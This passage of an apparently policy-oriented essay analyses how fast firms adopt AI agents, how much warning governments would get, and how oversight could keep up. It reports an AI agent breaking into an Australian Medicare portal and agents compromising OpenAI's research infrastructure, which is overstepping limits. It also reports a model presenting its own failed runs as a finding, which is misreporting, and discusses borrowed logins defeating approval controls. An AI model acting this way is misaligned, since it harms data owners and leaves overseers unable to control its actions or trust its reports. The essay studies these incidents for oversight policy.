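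Companies that had invested more in their organization before 2022 were also more likely to adopt. The researchers approximated this investment by adding up years of spending on sales, management and administration, then dividing by the number of employees. The link fits the idea that firms need complementary investment before AI is worth buying. But when technology companies and others that do a lot of research are excluded, the link is half as strong and no longer statistically significant. Adoption has a similar link with research spending, which holds with or without those companies.

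Within firms, use was broad but uneven. In a sample of 1,764 organizations six months after adoption, junior employees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while executives and managers sent fewer. More than half of users wrote or edited documents with the product. The researchers don't know how many people each firm employs in each role, so they can't tell what share of a firm's accountants or lawyers use it.

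Both studies cover only OpenAI's customers. A firm that switches from Anthropic's agent to Codex appears as a new user, even if its agents do the same work as before. A firm that Chatterji and colleagues classify as a non-adopter may rely heavily on another provider. Usage data from one provider can therefore show how its customers behave, but not how much of the economy's work agents do.

### Revenue and the wages of office workers

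Revenue avoids some of these problems, because companies rarely keep paying for tools that nobody uses. OpenAI said its annualized revenue, the latest month's figure multiplied by twelve, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $30 billion in April 2026.

In December 2025, Patel suggested comparing such figures with what the world's knowledge workers earn, which he put at tens of trillions of dollars a year. If that total is $30 trillion, the two companies' combined revenue at the end of 2025 was about 0.1% of it, and revenue of $100 billion would be about 0.3%.

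So by Patel's measure, AI has replaced very little office work. But revenue is growing fast. If it tripled every year from $100 billion, it would reach a tenth of those wages in just over three years. A low share in 2026 is therefore compatible with sudden uptake later in the decade, if this growth continues.

Comparing AI revenue with knowledge workers' wages can also understate how much work agents do, and the error grows as AI gets cheaper. Suppose an agent does work that would have cost $100 in wages, and its developer charges $5. If agents took over $3 trillion worth of work at that rate, AI companies would earn $150 billion, which is only 0.5% of all knowledge workers' wages, even though agents would be doing 10% of the work. The comparison can also overstate agents' work, because a good deal of today's revenue comes from people who use chatbots for homework, recipes and conversation,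 which replaces no wages.

Patel used the gap as evidence that models lack important abilities. The gap would also exist if models had the abilities but firms had not yet prepared to use them, so revenue alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Is integration or capability holding use back?

The two explanations lead to different predictions about who uses AI and when. If integration work is the main obstacle, firms with access to the same model should differ widely in how much they use it, and use should keep growing between model releases as firms finish that work. If capability is the main obstacle, use should rise at many firms at once whenever a better model comes out.

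| Observation | If integration is the main obstacle | If capability is the main obstacle | What the OpenAI studies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with the same models | Wide differences | Small differences where the work is similar | Wide differences, but the work also differs |
| Growth at existing customers | Steady between releases | Steps at releases | Nearly fourfold in nine months, with no comparison against release dates |
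| Timing of acceleration | Depends on when each customer started | The same for all customers | The same for all, in early 2026 |

Johnston and colleagues point out that use of agents differs between customers with access to the same model. If only the model mattered, they argue, use should look similar across these customers, so management, skills, access to files and arrangements for checking work must matter too.

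This is plausible, but people also use AI for different things. Someone who wants a recipe doesn't need an agent that can run for an hour, and a model may write good code but draft poor contracts. In that case, a company of programmers would use Codex more than a law firm even if neither had any integration work left. It would be better to compare similar departments with similar tasks, but neither study does this.

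Chatterji and colleagues found that use accelerated in early 2026 among customers regardless of when they had started. If preparation took eighteen months, a firm that started in January 2024 would have accelerated in mid-2025, and one that started in September 2025 would not accelerate until 2027. Because customers accelerated together, the researchers conclude that something must have affected them broadly.

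Better models are an obvious possible cause of the growth in use, but OpenAI also changes its products, prices and usage limits, and many companies start new budgets in January. Newer models may also write longer answers, which would increase the amount of text even if people gave them no more work. AI companies release models so often that there are few long gaps in which to see whether use grows without a new one.

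Growth at existing customers may have come from firms getting better at using the models they had, from better models, or from both.

One experiment comes closer to separating the two because it gave AI to workers without changing their firms. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), which Johnston and colleagues discuss, followed workers who received a tool for email, meetings and writing. They saved time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that the number or mix of their tasks changed. One would expect this if larger gains require firms to redesign jobs. However, the tool was weaker than current agents and could not have taken over most tasks even in a redesigned job.

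### Tests on real work

Evidence on capability alone has to come from tests in which preparation isn't the obstacle. Epoch AI has run several such tests on its own employees' work. These are useful because its staff know AI well and don't need anyone else's permission to use it.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how an Epoch researcher tried to hand over three of his own tasks to AI in February 2026. He asked an agent to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, and it produced a working site with wrong results. Another model wrote an article, but after two rounds of comments it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. A third agent copied a finished article to a newsletter site but made up the footnotes. The researcher spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, and gave agents a 10% chance or less of managing any of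 them by the end of the year.

Epoch then turned the idea into a regular test covering five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. A manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

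The mistakes in that test suggest missing information wasn't the main problem. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Better records or more permissions would not have prevented either mistake.

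In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still did not meet the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. But models still tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own work to better work by people.

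Epoch started using a model quickly once it was good enough. Hong and colleagues had to remove a task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. For this task at least, capability was the obstacle, and very little integration work remained once a model could do it, though a hospital or bank would have taken longer.

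Other tests also find low rates of fully acceptable work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, such as design and data analysis, and asks people to compare the results with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test first appeared. In AA-Briefcase, models use thousands of messages, transcripts and data files to work on office projects that would take people weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model met every requirement on only 3% of tasks.

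These results are strong evidence that in 2026 agents could not replace most remote workers outright, however well firms prepared. They are weaker evidence about smaller tasks. A firm can gain from an agent that does part of a project if a person can easily finish the rest, and for such work integration may already be the main obstacle.

### What happened when factories adopted AI

The clearest evidence that integration is costly comes from American manufacturing and concerns an older kind of AI, such as machine vision for inspecting products and software that predicts when equipment will fail. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Erik Brynjolfsson, studies these technologies using Census Bureau surveys of factories for 2017 and 2021.

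Factories that adopted AI became less productive at first, by 1.33 percentage points in a simple comparison. Firms that choose to adopt AI differ from others in ways that also affect productivity, and when the researchers corrected for this, the estimated loss was about 60 points. A loss that large would threaten many factories' survival, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. Adopters also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, as we would expect if they were rebuilding production while trying to keep it running.

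Older businesses had the largest losses. Some had stopped using management practices such as setting production targets and tracking performance, which accounted for about a third of their loss. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, completing the J-curve of early losses and later gains. Part of that faster growth is survivorship bias, because factories that failed were no longer counted.

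Weak productivity figures in 2026 could therefore be the early part of a similar curve. But an office that adopts an agent doesn't have to stop a production line or buy a robot, so the initial loss should be smaller and shorter. In a related point about electricity, Johnston and colleagues argue that companies can try new ways of working with agents at relatively low cost.

### Why software came first

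Agents were both more capable and better integrated in programming than in other work. Code is already digital and easy to divide into parts, and tests like those used in the Bun rewrite made it easier for AI companies to train models and for customers to trust the results. A programming agent can also find most of the information it needs in the code, whereas an accounts agent might have to ask a clerk.

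AI companies also had a financial reason to concentrate on software engineering. Epoch AI's February essay puts the number of software engineering jobs in the United States at about 1.7 million, with median pay of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives about $226 billion for software and $25 billion for writing. Progress in writing is also harder to measure, which makes it harder for developers to train models for it.

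Because software had both advantages, we can't tell from its early lead which one mattered more. That lead also doesn't guarantee that faster programming produces more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), another study that Johnston and colleagues discuss, finds that large gains on individual tasks only partly increase final output, because people still have to do the later steps.

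Other occupations are behind engineering in adopting agents. In June 2026, Codex produced 1.9% of the text that the average legal employee with a company account got from OpenAI's tools. For engineers, the share was 26.8%, up from about 5% in January. The legal share may rise as quickly once it starts to, but lawyers have no equivalent of a test suite for checking whether a contract will hold up in court.

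## How much warning would gradual or sudden uptake give?

A government that wants rules in place before agents do half of all suitable office work needs a warning time longer than its response time, which is the time from the signal until the rules are working. Otherwise the rules will be late even if the government starts on them the day the signal appears.

### From 5% to half of all suitable work

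The threshold model, in which firms adopt agents once the total cost falls below what the work is worth to them, gives a rough warning time, measured here as the time uptake takes to rise from 5% (the signal) to 50% (the level that matters). On a bell curve, 5% lies 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, so the warning time is 1.645σ / g years, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural log of the work's value across firms and g is the yearly fall in the natural log of total cost. With σ = 1.5, the warning time is about 11 years if total cost falls by 20% a year and about 50 weeks if it falls 13-fold a year.

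A cautious government might wait for 10% uptake, perhaps because the 5% figure comes from a single survey. It would then have a little under nine years left in the slow case and nine months in the fast case.

Uptake that starts slowly can also speed up suddenly. If total cost fell by 20% a year until uptake reached 20%, and a drop-in agent then cut that cost to a tenth, uptake would jump past 50%. A government extrapolating the curve at 5% uptake would expect 11 years of warning before uptake reached 50%, but would get five and a half.

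### How long a response takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices, had another year. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready in time. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in those products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

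The response will have taken six years and seven months from proposal to application for the first group of systems, and seven years and three months for the second. The 16-month postponement for the first group is by itself longer than the entire warning time in the fast case.

Legislators have also moved faster. In September 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, California passed SB 53, which requires AI companies to be more open about safety. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* cites that interval to criticize Amodei's early 2026 proposal to start with transparency laws and add binding rules later. Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years, but a relatively light law had taken almost three.

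Officials who already have the necessary powers can act within months. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. The table shows how far uptake would have risen if each of these responses had started when uptake was 5%.

| Response | Time taken | Uptake by then if cost falls 20% a year | Uptake by then if cost falls 13-fold a year |
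|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order on ChatGPT | 4 months | 5.5% | 14% |
| California's SB 53 | 2 years 10 months | 11% | Over 99% |
| EU duties for the first high-risk group | 6 years 7 months | 25% | Over 99% |

All three would arrive in time if uptake were gradual, but only the Italian order would if it were sudden, and that was a temporary measure against one product. Parliaments can legislate quickly in an emergency, as Britain's did when it passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. But they need to recognize the emergency first, and a law passed that quickly doesn't come with technical standards or trained inspectors.

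### What early users find out

Besides providing additional years, slow diffusion helps because the first firms to use agents discover many of the failures while most other firms can still avoid them.

Suppose agents make a sales tax error that auditors find only two years later. If every firm that adopts agents when uptake is 5% has the error, auditors find it when uptake is about 9% in the slow case. In the fast case, uptake has reached 96% by then, and almost every firm has the same error in its accounts.

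Rare failures also become visible only after a lot of use. Among 10,000 firms, the rise from 5% to 50% uptake produces about 25,000 firm-years of agent use in the slow case and about 2,200 in the fast one. A failure that happens once in 1,000 firm-years would therefore occur about 25 times in the slow case before half of the firms had adopted agents, but only about twice in the fast case. Twenty-five cases may be enough for an insurer to set a price or for a regulator to find a common cause.

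This argument is strongest for failures that come from the workplace, such as giving an agent too many permissions, because later users are likely to repeat them. It is weaker for failures that come from the model. A hospital that adopts in the eighth year will buy an agent that didn't exist in the first, and the old agent's faults may be a poor guide to the new one's. Early users are also unusual, since many are software companies with automated tests that catch mistakes a hospital would miss.

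### Quiet statistics

The delays that give early users time to learn can also make later changes harder to foresee. Output and employment change little while firms are still doing integration work, so anyone who watches only those figures may conclude that AI is not advancing much. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes how little daily life changed when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, a milestone people had discussed for decades.

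Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued against relying on economic output in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). The date that matters to him is the "point of no return", when people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe lose most of their ability to do so. That could happen before AI noticeably accelerates world growth, for instance if AI systems become very good at research or persuasion while still doing little ordinary work.

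GDP is also a noisy measure. Suppose agents take over work that employs 1% of the American workforce, and within three years those workers are producing just as much elsewhere. Output would rise by about 1%, or a third of a percentage point a year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's first estimate of annualized quarterly growth typically differs from its latest estimate by more than a percentage point, so statisticians could easily miss the change while it was happening.

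How much this matters depends on the danger. Employment figures would change as mass unemployment developed, though perhaps too late to prevent it. If the danger comes from a few very capable systems in one company, national statistics might never give a useful signal.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated in 2021 whether economic growth would speed up visibly before AI transformed the world. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, which would be hard to miss. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy, someone will build a slightly weaker one that is already very valuable, and many people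 will be trying to profit from it.

Yudkowsky thought the last improvements to AI might matter far more than the earlier ones, just as a fairly small difference between human and chimpanzee brains had a large effect. He also expected regulation to keep weaker systems out of large parts of the economy, such as housing and medicine. AI could then become dangerous while economic growth still looked normal.

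Integration work weakens Christiano's argument, because a valuable system raises output only once firms can use it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organizations adapt slowly, growth could stay normal for years even if capabilities improve smoothly. Yudkowsky disagrees with them about almost everything else, but both views imply that normal economic statistics would be poor evidence that AI systems are weak.

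Christiano and Yudkowsky found one forecast to compare, the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it at less than 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had thought this about twice as likely, the result is modest evidence for his view of how abruptly capabilities can improve, but it doesn't test either man's expectations about economic output.

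### Agents inside AI companies

An AI company can use its own agents before it sells them, and it has less integration work to do than almost any customer. Its staff know the models, its work is already digital, and it doesn't need a contract with a vendor.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, until June, agents in the company's research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which may produce much more or much less than a person's workday. People still set research priorities, and they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

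OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Research tasks given to agents | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
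| Monitoring training runs | 79% from August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% from August to mid-October |

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increase in success doesn't measure capability alone. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, success would rise even with the same model. They might also have started handing over harder tasks, in which case the figures understate the improvement.

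The list-price cost of the median researcher's agent use also rose, from more than $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. More expensive models may account for part of the increase.

None of this would appear in national figures. A company with 5,000 employees has about 0.003% of the American workforce, so agents could do all of its work without changing the results of any survey of uptake. Yet faster AI research could bring forward the drop-in agent on which the sudden forecast depends. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, calls the effect of AI on AI research probably the most important question and says outsiders probably could not see it. Outsiders can now see some of it because OpenAI chose to publish, and the company thinks that it and its competitors should be required to.

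The people who see this signal first can also respond fastest. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. But fast responses aren't always effective. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and within a week the computing power devoted to them in the affected research had fallen by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

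### Three months in Australia

Warning signs help a government only if it learns of them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website after trying and failing to get unpublished data from a different agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament.

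| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
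| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident only when it looked back over billions of test and training runs. It then took four weeks to send a message, which went to an inbox for tips from the public. The Australian government accounts for only nine of the 92 days, some of which it spent confirming that the report was genuine.

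The harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, as saying that the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. He called the delay in reporting "utterly unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and acknowledged that it should have responded better. OpenAI might have reported a more serious breach sooner, but it would still have had to find it first.

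If uptake took 11 years to go from 5% to 50%, a 92-day delay would use up about 2% of the warning time. If it took 50 weeks, the same delay would use up more than a quarter. The case also weakens the argument that early users will encounter failures first. The agent was running inside OpenAI, without the usual safeguards of its public models, so no customer could have reported the problem.

### Forecasts that were too slow

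Governments could start earlier if they acted on forecasts instead of waiting for events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

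| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
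| Solving a famous open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

Most of these misses have the same cause. Capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, and many forecasters, including Todd, gave too much weight to the possibility that progress would slow again. The table is therefore closer to one large error than to five separate ones. Eighteen months is also a short period, and not every forecast was too low. Todd's estimate of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

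Todd had expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it scored 94% in September 2026, more than three years earlier. A government that had timed its preparations to his forecast would have lost more time than uptake would take to rise from 10% to 90% in the sudden case.

Forecasters expected capabilities to arrive later than they did, and were right about the economy. Kokotajlo warned about this combination, but the gradual forecast also predicts it. Todd's record therefore gives governments a reason to expect better agents sooner, but little evidence about how quickly firms will use them.

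### Which indicators move first

The earliest public sign of a better model may be its pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures and proposed that AI companies use this measure to set shared safety standards. METR, which evaluates AI models, analyzed the data, and Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

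The steep fall may have an ordinary explanation, even though it looks like a warning. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall partly reflects OpenAI catching up and may not continue.

Loss can also give false reassurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127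 and 149, respectively.

Other indicators move later, and some of them are less misleading. This ranking, from earliest to latest, is a judgment based on the evidence above.

| Indicator | When it moves | How it can mislead | How easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Before a model's release | It leaves out later training, and a jump can reflect a backlog | Very |
| Agents' success on AI companies' own work | Around or before release | Staff choose the tasks, and companies choose what to publish | Fairly |
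| Incidents and near misses | Once anyone runs the agents | A low count may mean that nobody looked | Very |
| Hours needed to prepare each new use | When better agents go on sale | Vendors may publicize their easiest customers | Not very, if the job stays the same |
| Firms that report any use | During early trials | One employee with a chatbot is enough | Very |
| AI companies' revenue | As customers use more | Falling prices hide growth in work, and personal use adds to sales | Fairly |
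| Uptake | As agents take over work | Surveys may count advice as work done | Not very |
| GDP and employment | Often years later | They stay calm during integration | Very |

The hours needed to prepare an agent for each new use offer the best compromise between early and reliable warning. They should fall before uptake rises, and they measure the work that matters most in the dispute between the two forecasts. If preparing an agent for supplier invoices took 600 hours with one model and 60 with the next, a government would have reason to expect a jump in uptake even if few firms had switched. No official statistic covers these hours.

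An early indicator that is often wrong can still be worth acting on if the action is cheap. Suppose three out of four alarms are false, preparation costs $10 million each time, and being unprepared for the real one costs $100 million. Acting on all four costs $40 million and avoids the $100 million loss. If preparation cost $30 million each time, acting on all four would cost $120 million, which is more than the loss it avoided.

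Governments and companies can also respond faster by agreeing on what to do before the signal arrives. Under Pachocki's proposal, each AI company would adopt limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the search for shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. A company that had reached its limit could turn to reinforcement learning instead, which would make its models more capable without a change in the loss measure.

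## Could oversight keep pace with either pattern?

A plan agreed in advance still needs people to carry it out, and a firm can add agents much faster than it can add people who know how to check them. Hiring and training could probably keep up with gradual uptake. With sudden uptake, people would review only a fraction of what agents did, so oversight would depend heavily on how well they chose what to review and how quickly someone could stop a faulty agent.

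### When tasks outgrow reviewers

Suppose a firm's agents do 1,000 tasks a day and a person needs six minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 100 hours a day, the work of 12.5 full-time reviewers. A year later, the agents do 10,000 tasks a day and the firm has increased its review staff by half, to 18.75 full-time reviewers. They can review 1,500 tasks a day, or 15% of the total.

The whole economy would change more slowly than this firm. If the number of reviewers grew by half every year, it would take about 5.4 years to match the ninefold rise in uptake from 10% to 90% of its eventual level, so reviewers could keep up with gradual uptake. If that rise took two years, they could review only a quarter of all tasks by the end, even if they had reviewed everything at the start.

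*What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) describes the same problem, drawing on a working paper by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu. Once text and code cost almost nothing to produce, the scarce resource is people's capacity to check them.

The firm can choose which tasks get its 1,500 reviews instead of reviewing whichever come first. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 tasks contain an error, or 200 a day, and reviewers catch every error in the tasks they check.

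| Method | Errors caught, out of 200 | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Review a random sample of 1,500 tasks | 30 | Correction of most individual errors |
| Review all 1,000 tasks it considers risky and 500 others | About 124 | Protection where it has misjudged the risk |
| Check every task automatically, then review what the checker flags and 830 others | About 182 | Independence, if the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent |

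The random sample catches few errors, but it estimates the error rate well. The estimate is 2%, give or take about 0.7 percentage points, so the firm would soon notice if the rate doubled. That is enough for work in which mistakes are easy to fix later, but not for work in which a mistake could send a payment to a fraudster.

The figure for review by risk assumes that the risky tasks, such as payments to new suppliers, contain 60% of the errors. If they contain only 10%, the firm catches 30 errors, the same as with a random sample. People who learn the rule can also get around it, for example by splitting a large invoice into several small ones.

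The automated checker in the example flags 90% of faulty tasks and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Reviewers therefore receive 180 faulty tasks and 490 sound ones, and have time to check 830 of the tasks that the checker passed. But if the checker runs on the same AI model as the agent, it may misread an invoice the same way the agent did, and the errors it misses could all be of one kind.

Automated checking also helps for less time than the table suggests. At these rates, the firm's reviewers could check every flagged task until total volume reached about 22,000 tasks a day. If tasks kept growing tenfold a year, that would take about four months. Almost three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, so a more accurate agent would help less than a more accurate checker.

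### Integration work that doubles as oversight

Some of the work that slows the deployment of agents also makes them easier to supervise. If an agent has its own account, the firm's activity records show which actions were the agent's and which were employees'. Limited permissions keep the agent out of payroll, and an approval step requires someone to review a payment before it is sent. A named person responsible for the agent has a reason to make sure these controls work.

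An agent that works through an employee's account can skip much of this. If it uses a clerk's login, the records show the clerk's name whether the clerk or the agent entered an invoice. If the clerk's manager also lends the agent a login, it can prepare a payment under one name and approve it under the other, even though the firm requires two people so that one can catch the other's mistakes. A drop-in agent could therefore spread quickly partly because firms had not built the controls that slower integration would have required.

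The reply is that agents using existing interfaces are subject to the same limits and approvals as people. If a clerk's account can't make payments above a certain amount, neither can an agent using that account. Utah, which lets several companies test AI systems that renew prescriptions, keeps the ordinary check at the pharmacy. A pharmacist can refer any renewal to a physician at the company, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it tries to "change as little as possible about how a pharmacist works".

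Existing limits work when software or another person enforces them and the amount of work stays about the same, but fail when they depend on people being slow. A clerk who may approve invoices of up to $5,000 and handles 50 a day can misdirect at most $250,000 a day. An agent using the same account to handle 2,000 invoices could misdirect $10 million without exceeding the limit. The pharmacist's check could also weaken if AI systems sent many more prescriptions to the same number of pharmacists.

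Vendors can build some controls once and supply them to every customer. Microsoft's invoice agent, for instance, comes with its own account and a daily limit. Controls at other organizations are harder to arrange, because a bank or an online shop may not know that a visitor is an agent. Weyl and colleagues suggest extending digital identity standards so that agents can prove who they are. If such standards were in place before a drop-in agent went on sale, firms could adopt the agent quickly without giving up accountability.

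### Utah's staged pilots

Reviewers can also check everything at first and then check less as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this in a one-year pilot that began in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterward each day. In the third, a physician checks a weekly sample.

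The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes stricter rules. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move on only if physicians have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and the system has never missed a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, that should block a prescription. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, and later audit at least 10% of them each month. The company must report a serious failure within 24 hours and return to full review. The regulator's description is probably the better guide to what the company must do, and under it progress depends on results as well as on the number of patients.

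These stages could let the same physicians oversee twenty times as many prescriptions, because going from two reviews of every prescription to one review of every tenth cuts the work twentyfold. However, they would be checking to a lower standard, and the early evidence for lowering it is weak. A system that makes a dangerous error in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without one. To rule out an error rate above 0.6% with the same confidence, physicians would have to review 500 cases and find no dangerous errors.

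Another Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, has higher thresholds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to review the first 250 renewal requests in advance and to agree with the system more than 98% of the time. For the next 1,000, physicians review the requests afterward and must agree more than 99% of the time. Agreement is an imperfect measure because physicians and the system can make the same mistake. An agreement rate also counts a trivial difference over the strength of a cream the same as a dangerous disagreement, unless someone sorts the disagreements by severity.

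The state's first pilot shows how long this can take. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a system that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. After about three months, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office didn't yet have good evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure in later stages. The state later raised the number of prescriptions Doctronic had to complete before moving on, from 250 in total to 250 in each group of medications.

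In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement late. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's blog post *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the system automatically refers difficult cases to a physician and that patients and pharmacists can ask for human review. The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the state.

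Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that renewing a prescription often takes individual judgment, because a patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. If physicians review only a sample of renewals, such changes may not be noticed in time. Each prescription still goes out under the license of a named physician, but in the last stage that physician may be responsible for nine prescriptions they never saw for every one they checked.

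Staging suits gradual uptake better than sudden uptake. Each Utah agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. It lasts up to a year, and the state can extend it twice, by up to a year each time. Sudden uptake could be over before a three-year pilot ended. Regulators could save time by applying what they learned from one product to similar ones, though they would have to judge how similar the products were. A state also can't change federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device, which could require federal approval.

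### Inspecting the companies that supply the models

Public agencies could inspect the most capable models instead of every task or every firm. A few companies supply these models, and the number of models doesn't grow ninefold when uptake does. A small team of good inspectors could therefore keep up with sudden uptake at this level, if they had the legal power to inspect and to act.

The European Commission has had such powers since August 2, 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if the model may pose risks across the EU, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover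 or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are more useful against sudden uptake than the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems, because the Commission can use them now.

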